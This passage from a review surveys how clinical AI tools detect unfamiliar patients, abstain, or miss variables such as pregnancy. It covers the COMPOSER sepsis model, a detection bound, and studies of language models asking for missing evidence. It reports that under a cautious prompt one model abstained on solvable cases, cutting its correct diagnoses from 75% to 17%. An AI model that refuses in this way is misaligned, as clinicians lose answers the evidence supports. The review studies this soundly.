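Kahya and colleagues distinguish "far" cases from "near" ones. For a model trained only on prostate cancer, healthy colon tissue is a far case and a different cancer in the same organ is a near one. They say early studies of pathology slides mostly used far cases. Their own detector compares each slide with a written description and one example slide of every diagnosis the model covers, and flags the slide if it matches none of them well. They report that it beat 40 existing methods on more than 14,700 slides, including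 near cases. The usual cut-off in such tests accepts 95% of familiar slides, so it wrongly flags 5% of them, the same rate as in the conformal example.

Alom and colleagues also tested their best detector on 33 samples of tumor types missing from the training data, all of which a classifier in clinical use had failed to classify correctly. The detector separated these from familiar samples with an AUROC of 0.976. The sample is small, but it is better evidence than deliberately mismatched images because a working system had already failed on these cases. However, the detector had much more information than a model that uses routine hospital measurements, since its inputs came from some 50,000 positions on the DNA.

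A hospital's images can be unfamiliar to a tool because of different scanner settings, even if its patients resemble those the tool was trained on. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests for models that predict cancer survival, in which scanner settings differ between training and testing.

### Asking a doctor to help the detector

*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds a doctor's judgment to an existing detector as images arrive one at a time. The software estimates a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar scores and selects images just on the familiar side, where it is most likely to accept an unfamiliar disease by mistake. For up to 5% of all images, a doctor gives a diagnosis or says whether the image is within the model's intended scope. The software stores these answers and adjusts the score of each later image according to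 which of the reviewed images it resembles. The underlying diagnostic model doesn't change.

The researchers tested CHILD on four collections of skin and tissue images that included diseases missing from the training data. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. The best existing detector accepted 73% of the unfamiliar images on average, with an AUROC of 0.755. CHILD did better, with an AUROC of 0.819, but still accepted 60%. The improvement was much larger on colorectal tissue, where the share accepted fell from 51% to 22%, than on breast tissue, where it fell from 78% to 77%.

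When Ye and colleagues chose the images for review at random but kept the rest of the method, the average was 62.5%, slightly worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from having some confirmed cases for comparison rather than from choosing which images to send to the doctor. The study used the datasets' existing labels in place of doctors, so the feedback always matched the labels used to judge the results. Busy doctors would sometimes be late or wrong, and the software would reuse their mistakes when scoring later images.

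### A patient group missing from training

The test closest to the pregnancy example is the second experiment by Ulmer and colleagues. Using about 59,000 intensive care stays from two US databases, they removed one group of patients from the training data and checked whether the models' predictions were less certain for that group. They repeated this for several groups, including Black patients, people admitted for planned treatment, and people with epilepsy, kidney failure or thyroid disease.

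Most of the models predicted deaths well, with AUROCs of about 0.85, but none of the methods reliably detected patients from a group left out of training, except when that group was newborns. Newborns differed from the other patients on more measurements than any other group did. Methods that measured how typical a record was did better than those that measured how certain the prediction was, but they were still unreliable.

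This was in 2020, and newer detectors may do better. But a better algorithm can't fully solve the problem if the measurements of the group missing from the training data overlap with everyone else's, as they may for people with epilepsy or for the woman with the unrecorded pregnancy.

A model may still work well for patients the detector fails to flag. If blood pressure and laboratory results predict death equally well in people with and without thyroid disease, for example, the model may be reliable for both. Pregnancy is more worrying for a model that recommends drugs, because the same measurements can call for a different decision in a pregnant patient. So developers should test whether the model's advice is still good for a group missing from the training data, as well as whether the detector notices that group.

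### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that abstains

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hospitals use models to detect it early, but these often raise many false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe a model, COMPOSER, that marks unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate" instead of giving them a risk score. They say no earlier sepsis model had such a check built in. They developed and tested it on the records of 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care units at two US academic centers.

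COMPOSER makes a new assessment every hour, in three steps:

1. It takes 40 routine variables, such as temperature, white blood cell count and age, and reduces the influence of old measurements. At the initial setting, a value from 24 hours ago counts for about 54% as much as a new one. Training then adjusts this rate for each variable.
2. A neural network compresses the record, and the software compares the result with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. It calculates a conformal p-value for each set. If both are 0.05 or lower, it marks the case as indeterminate and stops.
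3. If the record fits at least one set, another network calculates the risk of sepsis, and the software raises an alarm if the risk is above a threshold.

The second step differs from the worked example because the developers did not choose the reference cases at random. They left out cases with too much missing data and cases that the model got badly wrong, using cut-offs that favored catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms. "Indeterminate" therefore means that the record is unlike the cases the model handles well, and many ordinary patients with incomplete records can get that label. The selection also means that the 5% limit on false flags no longer applies to patients in general.

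COMPOSER abstained much more often than that. Depending on the hospital and department, it marked 14% to 28% of hourly assessments as indeterminate for patients without sepsis, and 6.5% to 14% for patients with it. A single abstention may not matter much, because the model assesses the patient again an hour later. In a typical patient group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every assessment marked indeterminate during the period that counted as septic.

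In intensive care at the second hospital, which had supplied no training data, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. For a unit with 20 beds, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the indeterminate label, but the two models also handle old measurements differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from abstaining. The reported positive predictive values were nearly the same, 24.3% and 23.0%. At similar sensitivity, an 85% fall in false alarms should have raised the positive predictive value much more, unless the two measures count alarms differently.

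The paper acknowledges that it isn't obvious how a clinician should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. It suggests separating indeterminate cases by reason, so that one with too much missing data could prompt the clinician to order more tests. A hospital could also track the weekly share of indeterminate cases and retrain the model if it rises. Tracking seems a good use of a weak detector, since a change across thousands of patients is much easier to detect than one unusual patient. COMPOSER also has unmeasured variables. For example, its 40 inputs included heart rate and white blood cell count but not pregnancy, which can raise both.

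*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER that adds a language model. When COMPOSER's risk score falls in an uncertain range, the language model helps by considering 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis. The conformal check still handles unfamiliar records.

### What happened when a hospital used it

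UC San Diego switched on COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose risk was above the threshold, an alert showed the main reasons for the warning. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already under way, or that they would tell the doctor immediately. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two each, and chose to tell the doctor in response to over half of them.

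Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% of patients died in hospital, while a statistical model estimated that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The reported benefit is therefore 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. After the launch, 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, compared with an expected 48.4%.

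More than half of the reported fall in deaths depends on a statistical estimate of how many patients would have died without the tool. The actual death rate before the launch was 10.3%, only 0.8 points higher than after it, a difference of about 9 lives. The higher estimate could be right, because the five months were mostly in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse, and the model adjusted for season, age, severity and several other factors. But if the model overestimated the expected deaths, it also overestimated the benefit.

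The study had no comparison group from the same months, because both departments used COMPOSER. The hospital had also spent half a year preparing for the launch, with surveys and teaching sessions for nurses, and this alone could have made staff more alert to sepsis. Boussina and colleagues say no other quality improvement project was running at the time, which rules out only one alternative explanation. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

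The alert could also have changed who counted as having sepsis. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can lead doctors to order both. If they began to treat milder cases, the death rate would fall even if nobody's chances improved. The departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, but a busy winter could also explain that rise. Measures of organ damage and other illnesses were similar in the two periods, so a large shift toward milder cases seems unlikely. The study did not examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need. Earlier testing found a positive predictive value of about 20%, at which roughly four in five alerts would concern such patients.

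A randomized trial could settle most of these questions, and Boussina and colleagues call for one. Researchers would also have to compare COMPOSER with the same model without the conformal check to learn whether abstention itself helps. The paper doesn't report how many cases were indeterminate during the five months or describe any message telling nurses about them. If an indeterminate result produced no alert, a nurse would have seen the same screen for a patient the model could not judge as for a low-risk patient.

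## What can be done about a variable the tool never receives?

COMPOSER's 40 inputs leave out pregnancy, so it gives the same result for two women whose recorded values match, even if only one is pregnant. Any other tool that uses only those inputs would do the same, and so would any added check that relies on them. For example, the measure of disagreement between models in *Toward Clinically Useful AI* also comes from recorded data, so it would be identical for the two women. A partly random tool, such as a language model, might give them different answers, but the difference would be unrelated to the pregnancy.

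Even when the pregnancy field is blank, real records often contain hints of pregnancy, such as a folic acid prescription or a nurse's note about a missed period. A tool can use these hints to detect some pregnancies, but there is a mathematical limit on how well it can do this.

### The limit on any detector

Let $P_1$ describe how often each possible record occurs among pregnant patients, and $P_0$ how often it occurs among other patients. If *A* is the set of records that a detector flags, its sensitivity *s* is $P_1(A)$ and its false-positive rate *f* is $P_0(A)$. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between these two rates that any set of records could give:

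$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)=\max_A\,|P_1(A)-P_0(A)|$$

The records that the detector flags are one such set, so

$$s-f\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)$$

The distance is 0 if every record is equally common in both groups, and 1 if no record occurs in both. At 0, a detector that flags 30% of pregnant patients also flags 30% of the others, which is no better than flagging patients at random. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on software agents that monitor their own failures, calls this limit a standard testing bound and says it covers everything the monitor receives, including reference records. Improving the algorithm therefore can't raise the limit for pregnancy, but giving the tool an additional input can.

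Suppose that folic acid or a missed period appears in the records of 40% of pregnant patients and 5% of other patients, and that the records are otherwise alike. The distance is 0.35, so no detector's sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by more than 35 percentage points. A rule that flags everyone with either sign reaches this limit. In the clinic described earlier, where 20 of 1,000 women are pregnant, it would flag 8 pregnant women and 49 others, giving a positive predictive value of 14%.

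The other 12 pregnant women have records that look like those of 931 women who are not pregnant. To flag 18 of the 20, the tool would have to randomly pick about five-sixths of the women without a sign. It would also flag about 825 women who are not pregnant. Its positive predictive value would be 2.1%, barely above the 2% of women in the clinic who are pregnant.

A detector may not reach even 35 points if its developers had no records of pregnant patients. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which applies the same bound to software for detecting AI-written text, points out that earlier results assumed both distributions were known. A developer with no pregnant patients in the training data knows only $P_0$. In that data, 5% or fewer of the patients have an entry for folic acid, and nothing marks it as a sign of pregnancy.

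*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) treats this problem in general terms and proves that, under fairly broad conditions, no method that trains only on familiar cases is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector if familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can fail even without overlap, but gives a method for cases where a minimum distance separates the two groups. These findings fit the test results for image detectors, which did well at spotting brain scans mixed in with retinal photographs and worse at spotting similar diseases.

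### The broken leg

A person can know things that are not in the record. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, in which a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should overrule the formula.

The example is convincing because the broken leg is easy to verify and almost certainly keeps him at home. It is also too rare for anyone to have included in the formula. Pregnancy is also easy to verify but less decisive, because it casts doubt on the model's advice without settling whether to prescribe the drug.

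Meehl also warned that people see broken-leg exceptions too often. Suppose a model gives the right advice for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor who overrules it for 4 patients because of facts that make its advice wrong raises the number of correct decisions to 94. If she also overrules it for 12 patients who seem to be exceptions but for whom the model was right, the number falls to 82.

Some of the early studies in Meehl's book support the warning. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his account of a study of 162 students at the University of Minnesota. A formula predicted their grades from their high school rank and an aptitude score. Counselors had both figures plus an interview, personality and interest tests, and an eight-page form, but they did no better than the formula.

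In another study, 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 students after interviewing them for 45 minutes to an hour, and a formula's average error was significantly smaller than theirs. When counselors knew the formula's prediction before making their own, they still tended to be less accurate than the formula, though this result was of borderline significance. With the formula, the weaker counselors predicted as well as the good ones. In a 1996 preface, Meehl wrote that at most 5% of 136 later studies had found informal human judgment more accurate than a statistical method.

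The early studies mostly concerned grades, reoffending and recovery from mental illness, so they don't show how often doctors are wrong to overrule a medical tool. The counselors' extra information was also much weaker evidence than a broken leg, because an interview can't establish what grades a student will get.

### Do doctors know something the score leaves out?

Overall accuracy can't show whether clinicians have useful information that a formula lacks, because they may have it and still weigh everything else badly. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test that separates whether clinicians have such information from how accurate they are overall. They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or intestines.

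Doctors often assess upper gastrointestinal bleeding with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and has nine inputs, including hemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and sex. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score doesn't include blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's record may not mention them either, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

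The researchers counted hospital admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They also counted it as the correct choice if doctors sent the patient home and then had to readmit them within 30 days. About 42% of patients met one of these conditions.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Share of other patients sent home |
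|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks at least as good as the doctors' judgment. Using it with a cut-off of 1 would have sent home more of the patients who did not need admission, but only slightly more of those who did.

To test whether the doctors had relevant information beyond the nine inputs, Alur and colleagues paired patients who matched on all nine. Suppose doctors admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home, and only the admitted patient turned out to need hospital care. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If doctors had no relevant extra information, swaps would improve decisions about as often as they made them worse.

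Among 1,000 matched pairs, swapping the decisions between the two patients would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in 2 (*p* < 0.001). This is strong evidence that the doctors' decisions were related to something outside the score. In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing, because the doctors made the same decision for both patients or the outcomes were the same. Doctors admitted most patients, which left few pairs that could provide evidence of extra information.

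The test doesn't show what the information was, and blood thinners are only the paper's example. Some of that information may have been in the record, because the score groups blood measurements into bands, so two patients in the same band can have different values. But the researchers report similar results with other definitions of the inputs.

A more serious problem is that admission can affect the outcome. Admitted patients could meet the study's definition by having an urgent procedure in the hospital, whereas patients sent home could meet it only by dying or returning. This could link admission to the outcome even if the doctors had no extra information. Alur and colleagues say the risk is much smaller because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure. They still list the effect of decisions on outcomes as a limitation of their method.

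If doctors do have extra information, the next problem is to use it without also accepting their imagined broken legs. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of patients whom a set of models cannot usefully tell apart. In such a group *S*, every model's prediction *f*(*X*) has almost no relationship to the outcome *Y*:

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X),Y\mid X\in S)|\le\alpha$$

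Cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and *α* is a small number. The software then checks past cases to see whether doctors' judgments are related to the outcome within the group, and uses them to adjust the prediction only if they are. This addresses much of Meehl's warning, because a doctor's hunches count only for the kinds of patient where past hunches have been informative. But the method needs many past cases, so it can't assess a fact that is relevant for the first time.

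The researchers tried the idea on 500 chest X-rays that eight models had assessed for collapsed lung tissue. All eight models predicted a collapse in 148 of the X-rays. The percentages in the paper imply that 106 of these predictions were right and 42 were wrong. The three radiologists each recognized between 8 and 20 of the 42 false alarms, but they also each missed between 7 and 29 of the real collapses. Counting both kinds of error, the radiologists made 41, 51 and 41 errors, compared with 42 for each model.

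The paper reports an improvement because it uses a correlation measure that is zero for any model that gives everyone the same answer. The radiologists also saw only the X-ray, and the correct answer was the majority view of five other radiologists. The result therefore shows people can see things in an image that models miss, but it isn't evidence about unmeasured variables. The emergency department study is more relevant because those doctors could talk to their patients.

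### Ways to supply the missing fact

The doctor in the pregnancy example has no private information yet, because she hasn't asked. Designers can prompt her to ask or find the fact another way, but each method requires someone to have foreseen part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would do in the example | What somebody must have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| List of unused information | Display "does not use pregnancy status" beside the model's advice | That pregnancy could change the advice |
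| Scope statement | Display "not tested in pregnant patients" | That pregnant patients are a group worth checking for in the training data |
| Required question | Ask "Is the patient pregnant?" before the model runs | That pregnancy matters, and that someone present can find out |
| Link to another data source | Search laboratory or maternity records for signs of pregnancy | That pregnancy matters, and where another system would record it |
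| Reminder triggered by the drug | Display "check for pregnancy" whenever a doctor orders the drug | That this drug may be unsafe in pregnancy or lacks data |

Software can print a tool's inputs automatically, but somebody has to choose which omissions to show, because the list of things a tool doesn't use is endless. A doctor who sees the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford score on one line might notice that blood thinners are missing, but she is much less likely to notice that pregnancy is missing from a list of 40.

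Many AI tools explain a prediction by ranking the inputs the model used, which doesn't reveal a variable it never received. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested such a tool with 16 clinicians who treat kidney disease or assess the risk of premature birth. The tool shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which factors influenced the prediction most, and a language model adds a written recommendation. The clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as without the tool. Senior clinicians examined the underlying data more actively than junior ones. The study was small and did not test a list of missing variables, but higher confidence without higher accuracy is a bad sign for cases where the tool lacks the decisive fact.

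A scope statement is more useful than a list of inputs if the developers know whom they left out. If the training records didn't include pregnancy status, the developers can't know whether any of the patients were pregnant, and they should say so in the statement. Disclosure rules may make developers publish such a statement, but a sentence in a manual won't help a doctor who is about to prescribe. If the sentence appears beside every recommendation, doctors may stop reading it, since it is irrelevant to most patients. The doctor also has to know that her patient belongs to the excluded group, and the doctor in the example doesn't know this.

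A required question gives the tool a new input, which raises the limit on detection. If 90% of pregnant women and 1% of other women answered yes, the distance between the two groups would be at least 0.89, compared with 0.35 for the hints in the record. In the clinic of 1,000 women, 18 of the 20 pregnant women would answer yes, along with about 10 who aren't pregnant. Women who don't yet know they are pregnant would still answer no, so some drugs would also require a pregnancy test.

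This works only if somebody asks the patient. A hurried doctor may click "no" without asking, which is worse than leaving the field blank. The software could withhold its advice if the field is blank, but a false "no" makes the patient look eligible. The form should therefore offer "not known" as an answer, and the tool should withhold its advice when a doctor chooses it.

A link to another data source saves the doctor from asking. Pharmacy records could show that a bleeding patient takes blood thinners, and a laboratory system could show a positive pregnancy test. But the two systems must identify the patient correctly, and the fact must be recorded somewhere. Early pregnancies often aren't in any record, so software should not treat the absence of a positive test as proof that a woman isn't pregnant.

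The reminder triggered by the drug avoids this problem because the drug's name is always in the order. It does not distinguish pregnant patients from others. If it appears for all 1,000 women, its sensitivity and false-positive rate are both 100%, so the difference between them is zero, which is within the limit. The doctor then has to ask or test to find out who is pregnant. This approach produces 1,000 reminders for 20 pregnancies. Designers could reduce the number of reminders by skipping patients who cannot become pregnant and by using the reminder only for drugs where a pregnancy would change the decision.

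For the woman in the example, the best choice is probably this reminder combined with a question whose answer goes back to the model. The reminder works even when the record is blank, and the answer lets the model withhold advice it has no basis to give. If another system already has the answer, a link to that system could fill it in.

### Variables that nobody has thought of

All five remedies work only if somebody has named the missing variable, or at least the group of patients or the drug it concerns. If a drug harms only people with a gene variant that nobody has studied, developers cannot add the variant to a list, ask about it or know which database to search. A general question such as "Is there anything important about this patient that is not in the record?" requires less foresight from the developer, but the clinician still has to think of the answer.

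The swapping test of Alur and colleagues can show that a tool is missing relevant information before anyone knows what that information is. If doctors' decisions predict outcomes among patients the model can't distinguish, the developers can interview the doctors and review the charts to find out why. They might learn that the doctors were asking about blood thinners, and then add that question to the tool. But the test can't detect a variable that doesn't influence the doctors' decisions, so it would miss the gene variant. Researchers might find the variant only later, by investigating why some patients did worse than both the model and their doctors predicted.

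## Can language models notice missing information and say that evidence is lacking?

A general question such as "Is anything important missing from this record?" leaves the clinician to think of the answer, whereas a language model can suggest some answers. For example, it can connect a nurse's note about a missed period with the drug on order, even if nobody wrote a rule for that pair, and prompt the doctor to check whether the patient might be pregnant. It can't determine which of two women with identical records is pregnant, but it can prompt the check even when the record contains no hint, because it only has to identify that pregnancy would matter for this drug in a woman of this age.

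In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) asked two models what else a medical expert would want to know about an invented 23-year-old who thinks she might be pregnant and takes "acne capsules". She doesn't name the capsules, which are isotretinoin, a drug known to cause birth defects. GPT-4o, tested in September 2024, asked for details of the medicine. OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model tested in January 2025, raised six topics, including a missed period and contraception, but did not ask about the drug. A model can therefore ask sensible questions and still omit the most important one. The study used only one scenario and models that are now old, and its prompt told them to look for gaps.

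Generating good questions is also a different skill from assessing how much evidence supports an answer. A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece, and no step counts the studies behind a statement. When a user asks how confident it is, the reply is usually generated the same way. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave fluent recommendations for patients outside the conditions in which the models had been validated, with the same confidence scores as for textbook cases.

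Training data may add to the problem. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) found that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, while FDA labels don't have this imbalance. A model could therefore learn more about what a drug treats than about who should avoid it.

### Asking before answering

According to *MedClarify* (2026), leaving key information out of a case raises the diagnostic errors of leading models by up to 10 to 15 percentage points. A model could avoid some of these errors by asking for the right missing information.

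Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested whether GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 notice missing information and say that evidence is lacking. Each model answered 300 medical questions twice, once with each of two prompts. Many of the questions had clinical details or test results removed. With the first prompt, the model was asked only to answer accurately and safely. With the second, longer prompt, it was instructed to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it was not.

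With the longer prompt, the share of answers that asked for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%, but the share that identified what the researcher had removed rose only from 8.3% to 19.4%. No model could have reached 100%, because some questions were complete or merely reworded. But 62% of the questions were in the two groups designed to lack details or test results, and even if every success came from those questions, the models identified the missing evidence in only about 31% of them.

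In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) examined whether the answer to a model's question improves its diagnosis. They tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra on 50 synthetic cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of its evidence. The models weren't told how much was hidden, and could give a diagnosis, ask for another fact or refer the case to a clinician. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence was available, Qwen still asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT.

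When Qwen requested more information and some evidence was still hidden, it selected a question from a list and received the answer. The researchers compared this with revealing a random hidden fact. Across 105 situations, Qwen then gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% with its own choice and 38.1% with the random fact, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.9 to 14.3 percentage points). In the 81 situations where the two facts differed, Qwen's choice led to a better result in 16, a worse result in 16 and an equally good one in 49.

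Qwen was also more willing to give a diagnosis after seeing the fact it had chosen, in 67.6% of situations compared with 57.1%, although the evidence for this difference was borderline. If the difference is real, a question can make a model more willing to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable. Yang and Wu ran this comparison on only one model, and the list made its task easier than that of a tool that has to think of the question itself.

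Similar failures occur with real patients. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found 42 patients for whom a model recommended action without gathering the information it needed. One patient took methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The system identified the interaction and recommended withholding methotrexate, but it overlooked that this could cause a serious illness to relapse and that the decision needed a specialist's input. A tool that recommends stopping a drug in pregnancy could also overlook the risk of relapse and the need for specialist advice.

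### Abstaining when the case cannot be settled

Sometimes no available question will settle a case, and the model should decline to answer. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "I abstain", which models almost never chose. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that models abstain more appropriately when given an explicit option to do so, while larger models and more advanced prompts bring little improvement. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, because a model can choose the least bad option as if taking an exam, whereas doctors' questions rarely come with a list of answers.

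Afrasyab's study used free-text answers. It counted an answer as unsafe if it gave a definite diagnosis or plan despite insufficient or contradictory information, without making the uncertainty clear or requesting what was missing. The longer prompt reduced the share of unsafe answers from 49.3% to 24.7% when another language model, GPT-5.4-nano, scored them, but by only 13.1 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same answers.

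Physicians who reviewed samples of the answers found GPT-5.4-nano far too strict. In a sample of 120, it rated 44% of answers unsafe, whereas a majority of the physicians rated 6.7% unsafe. The longer prompt probably makes models more cautious, since both scoring models rated fewer answers unsafe with it, but the true rate of unsafe answers may be much lower than 49%.

Afrasyab also checked whether the longer prompt stopped models from diagnosing cases that had all the necessary information.

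| Model | Unsafe answers, plain prompt | Unsafe answers, longer prompt | Change in correct diagnoses on complete cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |

Gemini's correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%, mostly because it began to abstain on cases it could have solved. Over all 330 complete cases, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The four models' losses average only about 19 points, so Gemini probably accounted for an unusually large share of those cases. A language model also scored these diagnoses, and no clinician checked them. Even so, the differences are large enough that a hospital should test such a prompt on its own model, including on cases with complete records, before using it.

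### Is there no evidence of harm, or evidence of no harm?

A model can have every relevant fact about a patient and still misjudge what researchers know about a drug. If it finds no reports of harm, it may call the drug low-risk even though nobody has studied the drug's risks. It would then be treating "no adequate data" as "reassuring data", which are separate categories in the four states of evidence.

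In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice and say when evidence is lacking about liver injury caused by drugs. Of the 47 drugs they chose, 22 were older ones that reference databases classed as harmful or not harmful to the liver, and 25 were recent or little known. In June 2026 they asked five models to rate each drug's risk from 0 to 100, assign a risk category and state their confidence. Each model assessed each drug three times under each of two conditions, which gave 1,410 responses.

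In the free condition, the model received only the drug's name and the rating scale, and answered from what it had learned in training. In the restricted condition, it could use only a packet of titles and abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. Software had sorted these records by whether they contained direct evidence about the drug and liver injury. If there was no direct evidence, the model's instructions were to abstain or give an uncertain answer, and not to treat the absence of evidence as a sign of low risk. If there was, the model could give a rating but had to cite records from the packet.

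The packets contained no direct evidence for 38 of the drugs. The second column of the table shows how often each model abstained on these drugs in the free condition. The third shows how many of the 12 older drugs that the databases classed as harmful received at least one confident low-risk answer (a risk score of 25 or less and a confidence of at least 70 out of 100). The last column shows how often the restricted model chose a definite risk category for the 9 drugs with direct evidence.

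| Model | Abstained without supplied evidence (free) | Harmful drugs, out of 12, with a confident low-risk answer (free → restricted) | Definite answers when evidence was supplied (restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 6 → 0 | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 8 → 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 28.1% | 12 → 0 | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8% | 12 → 0 | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5.3% | 12 → 1 | 25.9% |

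Restriction almost eliminated the unsupported reassurance and also reduced false alarms. For the 10 older drugs that served as harmless controls, Qwen and DeepSeek gave seven high-risk answers in the free condition, and no model gave any in the restricted condition.

The drawback was that users got no risk rating for 38 of the 47 drugs, because every model abstained on all 38. When the packet contained direct evidence, four of the models nearly always gave a definite answer. Qwen did so in only about a quarter of its responses and otherwise chose "uncertain".

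Some of the abstentions were also mistaken. A later search of PubMed titles and abstracts found direct evidence for 5 of the 38 drugs. The original packets had therefore covered only 9 of the 14 drugs that had such evidence. The reference databases classed four of the five missed drugs as harmful. A doctor who read "no direct evidence" for one of these would have been misled by the incomplete search, even though the model had followed its instructions.

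A real tool could reduce unnecessary abstentions by using more sources. Shi and colleagues left drug labels and liver-safety databases out of the packets, partly because they used such databases as the answer key. When they gave DeepSeek and Qwen the information from the answer key, neither model still abstained on any of the 32 drugs with a clear classification.

The audit doesn't show that the models could recognize a lack of evidence by themselves. Software selected the records that counted, and the prompt instructed the models to abstain, so the 100% rate measures how well they followed instructions. In another test, of DeepSeek and Qwen, stronger wording about uncertainty made the models abstain more often, but they still gave some false reassurance. Giving them unsorted abstracts increased abstention substantially, which suggests that these two models could do part of the sorting themselves.

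Some of the low-risk answers were reasonable advice. The databases classify metformin and losartan as harmful to the liver, although both are common drugs. Two experts reviewed 24 low-risk answers from the free condition. One found all of them reasonable, while the other found 3 inappropriately reassuring. In one of those 3, the low-risk category was defensible, but the model had given a risk score of zero with high confidence. Both experts agreed with all 15 abstentions they reviewed.

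### A pharmacist working with a language model

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared pharmacists working with and without a model's help. They wrote 40 fictional cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties, containing 91 prescribing errors based on real error reports. Six pharmacists from two hospitals reviewed some cases alone and others with advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of five models in earlier tests. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the problem and the drug, recommended an acceptable action and posed no significant risk to the patient.

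Working alone, the pharmacists identified 46% of the errors and the model identified 51%. Together they identified 61%. They also identified 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times as many as the pharmacists alone. But the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38). With six pharmacists, the study was too small to distinguish a useful improvement from chance.

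The pharmacists did worse on dosing errors with the model (43%) than without it (52%). Ong and colleagues suggest that the model may not have learned current dosing guidelines, and they note that wrong AI predictions have also made radiologists less accurate. The positive predictive value was similar with the model (57%) and without it (52%), so more than 4 in 10 of the problems pharmacists reported with its help did not match the expert panel's list.

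The pharmacists and the model in this study received notes and prescriptions that contained the errors. The study therefore tested whether a model can point out a problem that a clinician has overlooked, but not whether it can recognize that a record is incomplete. Studies in working clinics, such as the Kenyan trial of the language-model tool AI Consult, provide better evidence of the effect on patients.

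### High marks for advice about pregnancy

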